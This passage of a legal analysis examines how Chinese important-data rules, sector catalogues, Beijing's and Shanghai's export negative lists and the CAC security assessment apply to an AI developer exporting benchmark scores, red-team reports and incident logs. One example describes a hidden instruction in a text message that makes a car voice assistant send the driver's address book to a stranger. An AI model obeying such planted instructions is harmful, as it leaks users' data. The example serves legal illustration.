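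A short check against Annex G is therefore worthwhile even on the narrow reading. The developer could record which factors it considered, why a leak would not cause the required degree of harm, and the date it last looked for a catalogue or notice. It would then have evidence from the time if a regulator later questioned the export, and would already have done much of the work needed to meet a two-month deadline.

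### Academic cooperation and trade

The exemption in Article 3 of the 2024 Provisions applies only to data without personal information or important data. It covers academic cooperation, trade, cross-border transport, and transnational manufacturing and marketing. A score table that a foreign customer requests before signing a contract is an obvious example.

The Article 3 exemption adds little, because general data without personal information need no procedure in any case. It therefore makes little difference whether a commercial evaluator in London counts as an academic partner. Article 3 does give a university's legal office an explicit provision to cite when it is nervous about sharing test results. But if a ministry designated a set of transcripts as important data, sending them to a professor would require the same assessment as sending them to a customer.

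Article 2 also applies to the condition about important data, so a transcript that might match Annex G but that no authority has designated does not need an assessment as important data, whether or not the cooperation is academic. But if the transcript contains volunteers' names or voices, it contains personal information, and the academic exemption no longer applies.

Article 4 has a related exemption for personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and then sends abroad again. If the developer's users in Brazil report faults to its Shanghai office, the developer can send the incident log abroad without any of the three procedures, as long as it has not added personal information from China or important data during processing. A file that combined the Brazilian entries with Chinese ones would lose the exemption.

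Personal information can also become important data if it covers enough people. Han Kun notes that some sector and regional catalogues set a threshold, such as 100,000 or 1 million people. Above that threshold, the exporter needs the security assessment even if an exemption for personal information would otherwise apply.

### What designation brings

Once an authority has designated a company's data as important, the company has duties that apply even if it never exports the data. Under Article 30 of the Regulations, it must appoint a member of its management as head of data security and have a department that monitors risks, runs emergency drills and handles complaints. If it handles important data of the types and amounts that regulators specify, it must also run background checks on the head of data security and on staff in key posts.

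Article 31 requires the company to assess the risks before it gives important data to another organisation. It must consider whether the recipient needs the data, whether the recipient is trustworthy and law-abiding, what harm a leak could do, and whether the contract and technical safeguards would be effective. These rules also cover recipients inside China. If an authority had designated the red-team report as important data, the developer would have to do this assessment before sending the report to an evaluator in Beijing. It would also have to sign a contract with data protection terms, check that the evaluator complied, and keep records of the arrangement for at least three years.

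The Regulations also require a yearly risk assessment, which the Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment set out in detail. The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security published the Measures on 18 June 2026, and the rules took effect on 20 August. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) explains that a company holding important data may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, but may not use the same firm for more than three years running. If the security of the data changes significantly during the year, the company must reassess the affected part. Companies that hold only general data are not required to do an assessment, but the Measures encourage them to do one at least every three years.

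The company must file its report within 20 working days of finishing the assessment, up from 10 in the December 2025 draft, and keep it for at least three years. The report goes to the sector's regulator or, if there is none, to the provincial or national cyberspace authority. An AI developer without a clear regulator would therefore file its yearly report with a cyberspace authority, but only after some authority has designated its data as important.

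Under Article 33 of the Regulations, the report describes the types and amounts of important data, where the company stores them, the risks and incidents it has found, and its data exports. It does not have to include the data themselves, so the developer would not need to attach its red-team findings. According to Geopolitechs, the assessment also covers risks from AI, including poisoned training data and models that memorise and reveal personal information.

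If the authorities find that a company's handling of important data may endanger national security or the public interest, they can order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses or fails to meet their requirements, they can make it stop processing the data, according to the official summary in Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026).

The yearly assessment does not replace the CAC's security assessment for exports. Under Article 52 of the Regulations, the authorities must coordinate the two and avoid duplicate work, but according to Geopolitechs they have not yet set criteria for letting one assessment count towards the other. For now, a developer with designated data would have to plan for both.

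## What sector catalogues say about test data and accident records

No national department has published a catalogue for AI, but regulators in other fields have classified test files, vulnerability reports and accident records. Their lists are the best evidence of what an AI catalogue might contain. The lists differ widely on accidents and test data. They are more consistent about undisclosed security weaknesses, which often count as important data even when the file is short.

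### Accident records in Beijing's list

Beijing's negative list identifies the data that need an export procedure when they leave its free trade zone. It has nine chapters, including one on AI training data. In the 2025 edition, the chapters on aviation, autonomous driving and medicine cover accidents in different ways.

The aviation catalogue is the strictest. The first entry covers flight data recorder data from civil aircraft accidents, and the second covers cockpit voice recorder data, including transcripts. Neither sets a minimum amount of data, so even a few seconds of audio from one crash would need a security assessment. A third entry covers data on an aircraft's condition, such as sensor faults, repairs and photographs of damage, whether or not the aircraft has had an accident.

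The chapter defines aviation data to include derived data, so a table of readings taken from a recording would probably still be on the list. The chapter does not mention investigators' written reports. It also does not apply to aircraft manufacturing, even though a manufacturer might hold a copy of the same recording.

The autonomous driving chapter has no separate entry for accidents. A company that turns an accident into a test adds the record to its scenario library, the collection of traffic situations it uses to test its driving software. The chapter lists accident, dangerous and edge-case scenarios as test data. They are important data only if they relate to vehicles' locations and either come from at least 100,000 vehicles or cover more than a certain length of road in one province, which the list doesn't specify.

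Another entry in that chapter covers threat intelligence, security incidents and hidden dangers relating to vehicles and the platforms that connect them, with no minimum. The Chinese word *anquan* means safety as well as security, so the incidents might include a brake failure. The entry describes these items as data on security threats, which suggests attacks more than ordinary faults, but a cautious company could not rule out the wider meaning.

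Under the same chapter, qualifying companies that lawfully test vehicles in Beijing's high-level autonomous driving demonstration zone can export the resulting data without any of the three procedures. They must first process the data as the authorities require and file to use the list.

The chapters on medicines and medical devices mostly set thresholds by number of patients. A company exporting reports of adverse reactions to medicines needs a security assessment once its exports in a year cover 100,000 patients. From 10,000 patients up to that threshold, it needs a standard contract or certification, and below 10,000 the chapter requires neither. The reports must leave out patients' names and contact details. The device chapter has the same two thresholds for adverse events, and both are more lenient than the national ones for sensitive personal information.

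These thresholds apply to the reports as personal information, but the reports can also be important data. Both chapters list health and treatment data on groups of 100,000 people or more, and biometric data on specific groups of 10,000 or more. They name adverse-event monitoring as one source of such data. The medicines chapter also lists research data used to show or improve a specific drug's safety, such as data from toxicology and animal tests. That entry sets no minimum number of people and mentions managing adverse reactions. A report on ten patients could therefore need an assessment if the company attached its unpublished toxicology results.

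### Security weaknesses in the other chapters

Beijing's chapter on cars, which excludes autonomous driving companies, lists undisclosed major vulnerabilities in cars and connected-car products. The banking chapter lists data that someone could use in a cyberattack on critical information infrastructure, including security flaws, test results and audit logs. Neither entry has a minimum. Both closely follow the wording of factors g and h in Annex G, so an AI catalogue could easily list the same kinds of data for models.

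The retail and services chapter deals only with membership data and has no important data entries, even though it covers consumer software and internet services, where a chatbot company might expect to find its own records.

The logistics chapter covers customs data on leading companies in fields that include AI, chips and biotechnology. These data count as important data once a logistics firm handles a quarter of such a company's import and export records in a year, or more than 1,000 of its declarations. This gives some indication of which AI companies matter most to the authorities, and so of which might be the "key enterprises" that Annex G leaves undefined.

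### The national guidelines for cars

Eight departments issued the final Automotive Data Export Security Guidelines (2026 edition) on 30 January 2026, and they took effect immediately, according to Zhao, Sima and Xu (2026). The guidelines apply nationwide, and Beijing's list incorporates the important data they define.

Han Kun's *行稳致远* (2026) counts 27 categories of data, 51 items and 29 rules for deciding whether an item is important. A company first finds the item that matches its file and then checks the conditions beside it, so appearing in the guidelines does not by itself make a file important data. JETRO's *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026) sets out the conditions in a table. Those closest to an AI developer's records are as follows, and meeting any one condition in a row is enough:

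| Record | Main conditions that make it important data |
|---|---|
| Research and design documents | A state major project or key research programme supports the work; the technology or product is on an export control list |
| Test scenarios | Data from 100,000 or more vehicles; 2,000 hours or more of real footage; 10 million or more original images; legible faces or number plates; sensitive sites; police scenes |
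| Driving algorithms, their source code and parameters | State support; a provincial or ministerial award; a possible effect on national technological security or the industry's competitiveness |
| Threat information | A vulnerability rated high-risk or above; a security incident rated major or above |

The first row is relevant to the dispute over factor f of Annex G. The Ministry of Transport's copy of the June 2025 draft explicitly includes test reports among research and design documents. A test report on a car is therefore important data under this entry only if it comes from a state-backed project or involves controlled technology. This is close to the narrow reading of factor f, but it adds state funding as a ground.

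The third row is much more open to interpretation. Han Kun points out that there is no technical list or numerical threshold for deciding when an algorithm might affect competitiveness, so companies have to argue each case. Han Kun also applies this condition to design documents generally, but JETRO's table and the June 2025 draft apply it only to algorithms, which is the safer reading. If an AI catalogue used the same condition for models' "test data", it could cover detailed results from any leading Chinese laboratory.

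Some conditions for test scenarios are easy to meet. Ten cars with one camera each, driving eight hours a day, would record 2,000 hours in 25 days. A single frame meets another condition if it shows a pedestrian's face at least 32 pixels across on the shorter side, although Han Kun's analysis implies that this condition would no longer apply if the face were properly anonymised.

The final version also treats real accidents more strictly than the draft did. The draft's condition on police work referred to law enforcement in general, while the final version specifically covers the scenes of traffic accidents and other emergencies to which the police respond, including scenes that someone could infer by combining data. A test scenario that faithfully reconstructs a single real crash could therefore be important data without reaching any scale threshold, though an invented crash would not meet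 this condition.

### Vulnerabilities and incidents in cars

The June 2025 draft had no entry for threat information, so the departments must have added it after consultation. Han Kun explains that the entry covers undisclosed vulnerabilities in vehicles and their platforms, the addresses of affected systems, and information on security incidents, attack methods and attackers. The concern is that someone could use this information to endanger vehicles.

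The guidelines don't define a "high-risk" vulnerability, but Han Kun suggests using the national standard for grading network vulnerabilities. For "major" incidents, Han Kun points to two emergency plans, under which an incident usually has to meet a standard such as the leak of 10 million people's personal information to count as major. One of them, MIIT's emergency plan for data security incidents, defines an incident as someone tampering with, destroying, leaking, or illegally obtaining or using data and causing harm.

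That definition excludes many of the events in an AI incident log. If a car's voice assistant gives a driver bad medical advice, no one has attacked or leaked any data. If a hidden instruction in a text message makes the assistant send the driver's address book to a stranger, the event fits the definition, but a leak of one driver's contacts would be far too small to count as a major incident. The flaw behind it could still be a high-risk vulnerability, in which case the report on the flaw would be important data even though the record of the harm was not.

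Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026) translates nine exemptions from the export procedures. Most repeat the general rules, but three are new and specific to cars:

- vulnerability data that the company has reported to MIIT and needs to export to fix the vulnerability;
- incident data that it has reported to MIIT and the relevant industry regulators and needs to export to handle the incident;
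- source code for a software update that it has filed with the market regulator and needs to export to remove a defect or carry out a recall.

None of the nine covers research or testing as such.

DLA Piper reads the three new exemptions as covering only personal information that is not important data. A sentence after the exemptions gives this reading some support, since it excludes important data from the "personal information" that companies may send. But MIIT said in its answers to the press that the exemptions cover important data on vulnerabilities, incidents and software updates, provided that the company exports the data to fix the problem and reports or files beforehand. Otherwise the export still needs an assessment.

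MIIT's reading makes more sense. Source code and vulnerability reports often contain no personal information, so an exemption limited to personal information would achieve little. The June 2025 draft also supports MIIT's reading. The words "not including important data" appear in its exemptions for contracts, staff records, emergencies and small volumes of personal information, but not in the three new exemptions.

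Under MIIT's reading, a carmaker could report a serious flaw and then send the details to a foreign engineer who will repair it, but would need an assessment to send the same details to a foreign researcher studying car security. An AI catalogue with similar exemptions would make it easier for a developer to patch its model with foreign help, but would do little for the evaluator in London, who judges the developer's safety work.

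Remote testing can also count as a data export. Han Kun warns that a foreign head office scanning a Chinese connected-car platform for vulnerabilities may need the platform's network layout or system settings. These are important data if the platform serves at least a million vehicles in China. The threshold falls to 500,000 if the platform also provides online updates to the power, chassis or safe-driving systems.

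### Head counts in finance and rules for industry

Financial regulators have put numbers on important data in a different way. The January 2026 draft of the financial information guide, which became final in June, covers companies that supply data or analysis capable of influencing financial markets. Linklaters sets out the draft's thresholds for individual users:

| Data on individual users | Important data | Core data |
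|---|---|---|
| Names, contact details, passwords, behaviour | More than 10 million people | More than 100 million |
| Accounts, assets and trades | More than 1 million | More than 100 million |
| Faces, fingerprints and other biometrics | More than 100,000 | More than 10 million |

The draft's threshold for important data is a hundred times lower for fingerprints than for names. A similar scale for AI incident logs might set a high threshold for ordinary complaints and a low one for conversations about users' health. Under the draft, institutions' trading data also qualify, whatever their volume, if disclosing or altering them could directly affect national security. An AI regulator would probably want the same option, since a log from one defence contractor could matter more than logs from a million schoolchildren.

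The draft also has a class for system operations data, which includes logs, security monitoring and security incidents. Under its four grades, general data can be "sensitive" or "ordinary". A company could therefore grade an incident log as "sensitive" and protect it more carefully than ordinary data, without treating it as important data.

MIIT's rules for industry and telecoms are closer to an AI developer's business. In its commentary on the 2021 draft of MIIT's data security measures, Han Kun read them as covering all kinds of software and IT service companies. The draft graded data by potential harm and did not list particular types, so a developer would not have been able to tell from it whether a given test report was important data. MIIT issued the final measures in late 2022, and its explanation of them describes more specific requirements for grading data and managing important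 data.

Car companies have had more detailed guidance, though not all of it is public. According to Han Kun, the documents they use to identify important data include a guide to connected and autonomous vehicles that regulators sent only to selected recipients. An AI catalogue could circulate in the same way.

### What an AI catalogue might borrow

If regulators borrowed from these fields, the effect on the Shanghai developer would depend heavily on which one they chose. The entries below are hypothetical:

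| Source of the approach | Possible entry for AI | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | System logs from AI accidents that cause death or serious damage | One conversation could need an assessment |
| Autonomous driving | Undisclosed model weaknesses, and large test sets built from real use | The red-team report would need an assessment, but a small test set would not |
| Medicines | Incident reports, counted by the number of people affected | A log covering 3,000 patients could leave without a procedure |

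The autonomous driving approach looks the most likely one for red-team findings. Similar entries appear in Beijing's chapters on cars and banking and in the national car guidelines, and they have a basis in Annex G. The national version is somewhat narrower because it requires a high-risk vulnerability or a major incident, while Beijing's autonomous driving chapter sets no minimum severity.

The aviation approach is less suited to ordinary AI incidents. Aircraft accidents are rare, while a popular chatbot makes mistakes every day, so listing AI incident records outright would leave the CAC with a huge number of trivial files. Regulators could still use the approach for a small class of disasters, such as an AI system shutting down part of a power grid.

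The thresholds for car data would be hard to apply to AI test results. Han Kun traces the limits on footage and images to rules on mapping and geographic information. A transcript of a model solving equations contains no roads or faces, so 10 million answers would not carry the same risk as 10 million street photographs. A regulator setting a threshold for AI would have to count something else, perhaps users or incidents, or grade the tests by subject.

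The history of the car rules also suggests that a first AI catalogue might be crude. According to Han Kun, the earlier rules defined some types of important data without specifying numbers or business contexts, which blocked exports that had little to do with national security. The 2026 guidelines relaxed some of these definitions. For example, DLA Piper notes that personal data on more than 100,000 people no longer automatically count as important data. However, the final guidelines are stricter than the draft on security weaknesses.

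Diplomacy may have helped car companies get detailed rules. Geopolitechs connects the guidelines with talks between China and the European Union, in which the EU complained that "important data" was too vague. AI developers might not get equally detailed rules without similar pressure. MIIT has also said it will revise the car rules as the technology changes, so even a good analogy between those rules and AI may soon be out of date.

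### AI inside a car, medical device or financial product

These rules apply directly, rather than by analogy, when a developer's model becomes part of a regulated product. The car guidelines cover software suppliers and autonomous driving companies as well as carmakers. Suppose the Shanghai developer supplies a voice assistant for cars, and its red team finds an unpublished prompt that makes the assistant unlock the doors. If the flaw is high-risk, the finding is important data under the guidelines, even if the developer calls the file an AI evaluation.

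If the carmaker is the data handler for these records, it would normally have to arrange the export. The guidelines would not cover the developer's tests of its base model on school mathematics, because those tests do not arise from designing, making, selling or operating a car.

The device chapter in Beijing's list applies to companies dealing in class II and class III medical devices, and it counts the software a device needs as part of the device. An AI program that reads scans to diagnose disease could therefore fall within the chapter if it belongs to one of those classes, but a hospital chatbot that only books appointments would not. If the chatbot began suggesting diagnoses, the company would have to recheck the chatbot's status before relying on the higher thresholds for adverse-event reports.

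The financial rules can also apply to a developer that does not think of itself as a financial company. Linklaters reads the January 2026 draft as covering technology platforms and financial news services. A developer that offered a chatbot for analysing shares might therefore have to grade its user records and incident logs under them. Under the draft, a dataset takes the grade of its most sensitive item, so the developer would do well to keep the chatbot's records separate from the rest of its incident log.

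## Beijing's export list for AI training data

Beijing's negative list has a chapter on AI training data, so it is more direct evidence than any rule for cars or medicines. One entry in the chapter mentions "test data", which could cover evaluation results, but the chapter's notes suggest that it does not.

### How a negative list works

The 2024 Provisions allow free trade zones to draw up their own lists of data that need an export procedure. One part of each list covers data that need a security assessment, and the other covers personal information that needs a standard contract or certification. Data that belong to a listed field but appear in neither part can leave China without an export procedure.

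The lists mostly relax the national thresholds for personal information, but they tend to tighten the rules for important data because they make public what the local authorities consider important. Beijing's lists also have some national backing. According to the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's explanation of the 2024 list, the national data security coordination mechanism approved that edition, and the city filed it with the CAC and the National Data Administration.

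Beijing published its current list, called the 2025 edition, on 11 May 2026. Five of its nine fields, including AI, came directly from the first list, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The new list extends coverage from the free trade zone to the whole city.

Under the Beijing government's 2026 management measures, the list is for companies and other organisations registered in Beijing that send data abroad, so the developer in Shanghai cannot use it. But suppose the developer has a subsidiary registered in Beijing that tests models there and wants to send its own results to the London evaluator.

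Using the list is probably not optional for important data, even though the word "uses" in the measures suggests that companies have a choice. The exemption in Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions ends once a region has publicly announced that the data are important, and a published list with a category headed "important data" looks very much like an announcement. If a data file clearly matches an entry, the subsidiary probably can't avoid the assessment by not filing. For personal information, using the list may be optional, since a company could follow the stricter national thresholds instead.

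### Filing to use the list

The subsidiary would file through the city's online platform. The Beijing government's 2026 application guide requires an application form, a signed undertaking and identity documents, plus any evidence of the company's security capability. The district authority has 10 working days to give a preliminary opinion. City departments then review the case together, with 10 working days each to respond. They can consult the sector's regulator or hold an expert meeting if the case is complicated.

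The form asks the company to list each type of data, why it needs to export it, an example, the amount and the foreign recipient. An example copied from a red-team report could be a working attack prompt. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but the subsidiary would do better to describe the type of prompt and ask whether a description is enough. For important data, the form also asks which authority recognised it as important. The subsidiary would probably have no name to enter for an evaluation result.

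The district authority then issues a notice with one of three results:

- The data are on the list, so the company needs an assessment, a standard contract or certification.
- The data are outside the list and can leave freely.
- The list does not apply to the data, so the company must follow the national rules.

The notice lasts three years, and the authorities can extend it for another three. If a company's exports change, it has 15 working days to update its filing. If a company needs one of the three procedures, it must report its progress within three months. District officials check whether actual exports match the filing, and can suspend the exports of a company that concealed or misreported them.

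Filing could be worthwhile even for a score table that the subsidiary thinks is harmless, because the subsidiary would get a written answer in the notice, while a company gets no such document under Article 2.

### The two entries on important data

The Beijing government's list has two AI entries for important data. One covers high-value sensitive data that a company collects or generates during research, development and design and that relate to the industry's competitiveness. Its examples are algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, base-model data, data-mining analysis and test data. The entry applies to model training, algorithm development, product testing and any other activity involving such data, and sets no minimum amount.

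This competitiveness entry does not define its main terms. A score table on a public benchmark should fall outside it, since anyone with access to the model could produce similar scores. Unpublished results comparing several training methods would be harder to exclude, because they could save a competitor months of experiments. The Chinese wording refers to the industry's competitiveness, so a company could argue that a result useful only to itself does not qualify.

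The other entry covers audio, images and text based on their content. It closely follows the national definition of important data but omits "directly". A transcript explaining how to make a dangerous substance easily fits this entry, even though someone would have to follow the instructions before any harm occurred.

A city's list cannot change a State Council definition, so the subsidiary could argue that the harm must still be direct. It could also argue that Beijing announced very little in the content entry, which repeats a legal test and leaves each company to apply it. This second argument is much weaker for the competitiveness entry, which names particular kinds of data.

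Both entries date from the 2024 edition, Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024). The 2024 text lists the activities after "including but not limited to", and the 2025 text ends the list with "other scenarios", so neither version limits the entries to training and testing. The 2024 edition also had a third entry, for AI data subject to China's technology export controls. The 2025 edition drops it and leaves those data to the export control and foreign trade laws.

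### "Test data" in a chapter on training data

According to its notes, the chapter covers only AI companies' exports of training data in the form of text, speech or images, and excludes video and other types of data. The notes define training data as the personal information and important data in "input data sample sets" used to train machine learning models. Judged by the notes alone, an evaluation result is not training data, because it is either a model's output or a score for that output.

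Most of the examples in the competitiveness entry are not training data either. Developers write an algorithm's source code and produce a base model through training, and neither is normally an input sample. Coding models do learn from code, but the entry refers specifically to the source code of AI algorithms. If the definition applied strictly, the entry would almost never cover several of the kinds of data it lists. Drafters who wanted to cover only training samples would be unlikely to have mentioned source code or product testing. On this wide reading, the notes only describe the chapter's main subject, and an unpublished evaluation result with real competitive value needs an assessment.

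The narrow reading gives the notes their ordinary effect, which is to define the chapter's subject. The chapter is titled "AI training data", not "AI". Notes also set limits in other chapters, such as the retail chapter, which applies only to membership data. The authorities kept the AI definition in the new edition, although they also kept the examples that conflict with it.

"Test data" also has a technical meaning that fits the definition better. Machine learning engineers often train a model on one part of a dataset and hold back the rest to test it. They call the second part "test data", and it consists of questions or samples, not results. Under that meaning, the list could cover a private set of test questions but not the model's answers and scores. Beijing's autonomous driving chapter uses the term in a similar way, for traffic scenarios that go into a test. However, the medical devices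 chapter lists test data next to process parameters and quality data from manufacturing, where the term more naturally means results.

The narrow reading is somewhat stronger because it relies on an express definition, while the wide reading relies on examples that may have been drafted carelessly. But the narrow reading is not strong enough to justify sending valuable unpublished results abroad without asking. The reviewing officials could reasonably cite the words "test data" in the entry, and the subsidiary would have to persuade them that the words mean something else.

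Even on the narrow reading, an evaluation file can become training data later, because a developer may train the next version of a model on the conversations in which it failed. Once the subsidiary does this with its red-team transcripts, they are input samples under the definition. They would still have to match one of the two entries, but the subsidiary could no longer argue that the chapter had nothing to do with them.

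### What each reading means for the export

Even if the narrow reading is right, it is unclear whether an evaluation result can be exported freely or falls under the national rules. Article 22 of the management measures applies the national rules to data from fields the list does not cover, so the answer depends on how the field is defined. The city calls the field "artificial intelligence" in its announcements, but the chapter's title and notes refer to training data.

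| How officials read the chapter | Ordinary benchmark scores | Unpublished transcripts of high competitive value |
|---|---|---|
| It covers test results | Free export | Security assessment |
| It covers only training data, but the listed field is AI as a whole | Free export | Free export |
| It covers only training data, and that is also the listed field | National rules | National rules |

The last row fits the notes best. Article 2 of the national rules would allow the subsidiary to send the transcripts to London without an assessment, unless an authority had already designated them as important data. The table applies only to files that contain no personal information.

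The subsidiary's preference can reverse when the data includes personal information. For model training, algorithm development and product testing, the AI chapter requires an assessment only once the data includes sensitive personal information on 50,000 people in audio or images, or 100,000 in text. The national threshold is 10,000. Read literally, the chapter requires no procedure for sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people if it comes from one of these activities and the company follows the separate security requirements for generative AI.

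Suppose the subsidiary has tested a health chatbot with 5,000 volunteers. The transcripts contain medical details but little of competitive value. If the chapter covers them, the subsidiary may be able to export them without a standard contract; otherwise, the national rules require a standard contract or certification. The subsidiary would therefore want a wide reading of the chapter for these transcripts and a narrow one for its unpublished research results, but it would have trouble arguing both to the same district office.

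### Beijing's reference rules

An annex to the management measures gives reference rules for classifying data, with examples of data that may be important. The row on AI services lists training data, algorithm source code, key component data and control programs that may affect national security and the public interest. Unlike the negative list, it does not mention test data or base-model data.

The list gives its examples for AI services in the same table cell as those for internet platforms. They include data usable for social mobilisation, digital profiles of sensitive groups such as veterans, and records on military and government customers. An incident log from a chatbot serving a ministry could match the example of government customer records even if the incident was trivial.

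The 2026 measures did not change the wording on AI. The AI row moved from 37 to 36 because the city removed a row on outsourced services, which cut the kinds of data the reference rules cover from 41 to 40. The status of the rules changed more. Under the 2024 measures, where a sector's regulator had no clear standard, the authorities had to identify important data "in accordance with" the reference rules. Under the new measures, they only have to consult them.

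The row on electronic information also changed in a way that could affect AI tests. In 2024 it listed product test data alongside the source code and parameters of basic products such as key chips, operating systems and large software. If a language model counts as large software, that entry referred to its test results more clearly than anything in the AI row. The 2026 version replaces these details with a reference to a 2024 industry guide on identifying important industrial data, so the subsidiary would have to check that guide.

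The annex begins with general rules for every field. One of them treats high-value sensitive data as important if a Beijing company collects or generates the data in research, production or management and they relate to industry competitiveness or production safety. This rule is similar to the competitiveness entry but isn't limited to training data. Another rule covers test data from automatic control systems in fields vital to the economy and people's livelihoods, which could include data from tests of an AI system that controls a power station.

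An evaluation result could therefore fall outside the AI chapter and still match the reference rules. A match would not automatically make the result important data, because the rules help the authorities draw up lists and present their criteria as examples. Treating the rules as a public announcement about a particular test result would be a weak argument, though stronger than the same argument about Annex G, because a regional government issued the rules.

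### Deploying a model abroad

The law firm Han Kun reads the competitiveness entry very broadly. In *千山叠璋，百川赴海* (2024), a commentary on the first edition, it warns that a competitive Beijing AI company may be exporting important data when it deploys its model on servers abroad. If so, the company would need a security assessment before launching the product there, even if it sent no user records or test reports.

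This conclusion depends on the wide reading. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, result from the training samples but are not samples themselves. They could count as base-model data only if the entry's examples override the notes, and Han Kun does not explain how to reconcile the two. Its warning also makes more sense for a secret model than a published one, because storing another copy in Frankfurt reveals nothing new if the developer has already put the weights online for anyone to download.

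Han Kun adds that working with a foreign organisation to develop, improve or test a model may be an export of training data. This is closer to the subsidiary's plan. The subsidiary would clearly be exporting training data if it gave the London evaluator part of its training set to check for test questions. It is much harder to say which training data have left China if the evaluator sends its own questions to a model in Beijing and receives answers. Training data would leave only if the answers reproduced some of the samples or the subsidiary supplied samples separately.

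Han Kun's reading could complicate the city's commercial plans. In May 2026 Guo Yonghao, the chair of Beijing Data Group, told China Securities Journal that the group would help AI model companies expand abroad, including by building cross-border service nodes and exploring ways to provide network links and computing power. An assessment could delay every launch that involved moving a competitive model to a foreign server, though it would not prevent the expansion.

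### Shanghai and other zones

Shanghai, the developer's own city, published a new list on 24 April 2026. As in Beijing, the list now applies to the whole city, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands application of negative list for outbound data transfers* (2026). China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) gives the list's four fields as reinsurance, international shipping, commercial trade and meteorology.

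Although AI is not one of the four, Shanghai's list has an entry for "AI datasets" in its meteorology chapter. The entry covers datasets made from important weather data, such as certain radar readings and disaster records. It excludes weather models and the datasets they produce by inference. Shanghai therefore treats the data that go into a weather model differently from the model and its output. The narrow reading of Beijing's notes relies on the same distinction, which is hard to reconcile with treating a model on a foreign server as an export of important data. But weather forecasts are meant for wide use, so the exclusion doesn't show how an unpublished attack prompt would be treated.

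Under the list's introductory notes, data from fields the list does not cover follow the national rules. AI is not one of the listed fields, so those rules apply to the Shanghai developer's files. China Briefing suggests that companies may benefit from simpler procedures for data outside the listed categories, but this applies only within the four fields the list covers. How the developer may export its score table, red-team report and incident log therefore depends on Article 2 and the national thresholds for personal information.

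Shanghai also has new reference rules covering 13 sectors and 40 sub-categories, the same totals as Beijing's. The developer should check whether they have an AI row like Beijing's before relying on the chapter's absence.

The Shanghai developer may also be able to borrow Beijing's AI chapter. Shanghai officials have said that companies there can refer to other zones' lists, including those on AI, according to China Daily's *Shanghai FTZ launches new cross border data service centers*. The developer should ask one of the service centres whether this applies to its case and whether it would need a separate approval. When Beijing borrows another zone's list, the city must study the demand and risks, approve the list and file it with the national authorities. For the Shanghai developer, borrowing would make sense mainly for personal information, because the AI chapter might also cover test data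 that no authority has designated as important data in Shanghai.

According to China Daily's *Guangxi FTZ unveils data exit negative list* (2025), Guangxi's 2025 list covers geographical and weather services, company credit, cross-border live e-commerce and overseas audiovisual production, none of which is AI. A national plan from June 2026 will allow zones and pilot cities to write more detailed lists. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reports that the government will also develop standards for identifying important data in industries including manufacturing, telecoms, cars and medicines. MLex does not name AI as one of these industries.

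### Beijing's March 2026 reform plan

Beijing has promised AI companies more help than its list currently gives them. On 27 March 2026 it released the third version of its plan for easing cross-border data flows, according to GMT8 Press' *Beijing releases the 3.0 version plan of comprehensive supporting reforms* (2026). AI is one of the plan's six priority sectors. The plan calls for a separate policy for each sector and for lawful ways to acquire, process, transmit and trade data, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases Its 3.0 Plan for Comprehensive Supporting Reforms* (2026).

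According to the Beijing government's explanation, the plan contains 27 new measures. The most useful for the subsidiary would be a smoother process for identifying and confirming important data. The subsidiary might then learn which authority to ask about an evaluation result, but the explanation does not name that authority or set a deadline. Its detailed example is from health care, where the city will work on rules for grading medical data and test a supervised export route for new medicines. It includes nothing as specific for AI, and the list that followed in May did not resolve the conflict over test data.

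The plan also expands commercial data sandboxes, which are controlled environments that take in sensitive data and release only approved data products. The subsidiary could place its transcripts in one, run the evaluator's scoring program there and export only the final scores. This would keep the riskiest material in Beijing, provided the evaluator did not log in from London to read it. Such remote access would still be an export, since the explanation of the plan mentions no exception for sandboxes.

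## The security assessment, from filing to decision

A sandbox would let the London evaluator have the scores, but the evaluator also wants the red-team report. If a ministry has designated that report as important data, the Shanghai developer can send it only if the CAC approves the export in a security assessment. The CAC's July 2022 measures, translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), set out the procedure. The 2024 Provisions changed who has to apply and how long an approval lasts, but kept most of the steps.

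### Self-assessment and filing

The developer first has to assess the export itself. Article 5 of the measures tells it to consider:

- whether the export is lawful, proper and necessary;
- how much data it involves and how sensitive they are;
- whether the evaluator can keep its promises about security;
- what could go wrong during the transfer and afterwards;
- whether the contract covers data protection fully.

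The measures set no time limit for this stage. It may take weeks, because the developer has to agree on a draft contract with the evaluator before it can file.

The application consists of a letter, the self-assessment report, the draft contract and any other material the reviewers need. The list does not include the data themselves, so the developer could describe the red-team report by subject, length and number of working attack prompts without submitting the prompts. The CAC may ask for more during the review, and Article 15 requires everyone involved to keep trade secrets confidential. Mondaq's *Guidelines for Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Applications* translates the CAC's first filing guide, which included a standard application form and a self-assessment template. The CAC has since replaced that guide, so the developer should get the current forms from the Shanghai office.

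The Shanghai office checks only that the application is complete. If something is missing, it returns the application and must list everything missing in one go. It forwards a complete application to the national CAC, which decides whether to accept it for review.

A developer that is unsure about a file may take a risk by applying for an assessment just to be safe. Mondaq's *New Regulations on Personal Information Collection and Use by Internet Applications* reports that, under the CAC's answers of January 2026, a company that volunteers for an assessment must follow the assessment rules even if it could have used a standard contract or certification. That answer concerns personal information. If the CAC took the same view of AI records that have not been designated as important data, a developer that volunteered its red-team report could be refused permission to export a file that it had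 been free to send.

### The time limits

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provincial office checks that the application is complete | 5 working days from receiving it |
| CAC decides whether to accept the application | 7 working days from receiving it |
| CAC completes the assessment | 45 working days from issuing the acceptance notice, with extensions |
| Developer requests a re-examination | 15 working days from receiving the decision |
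| CAC decides the re-examination | None |
| Approval remains valid | 3 years from the date of the decision |
| Developer applies to extend the approval | Within the last 60 working days before it expires |
| CAC decides on the extension | None |

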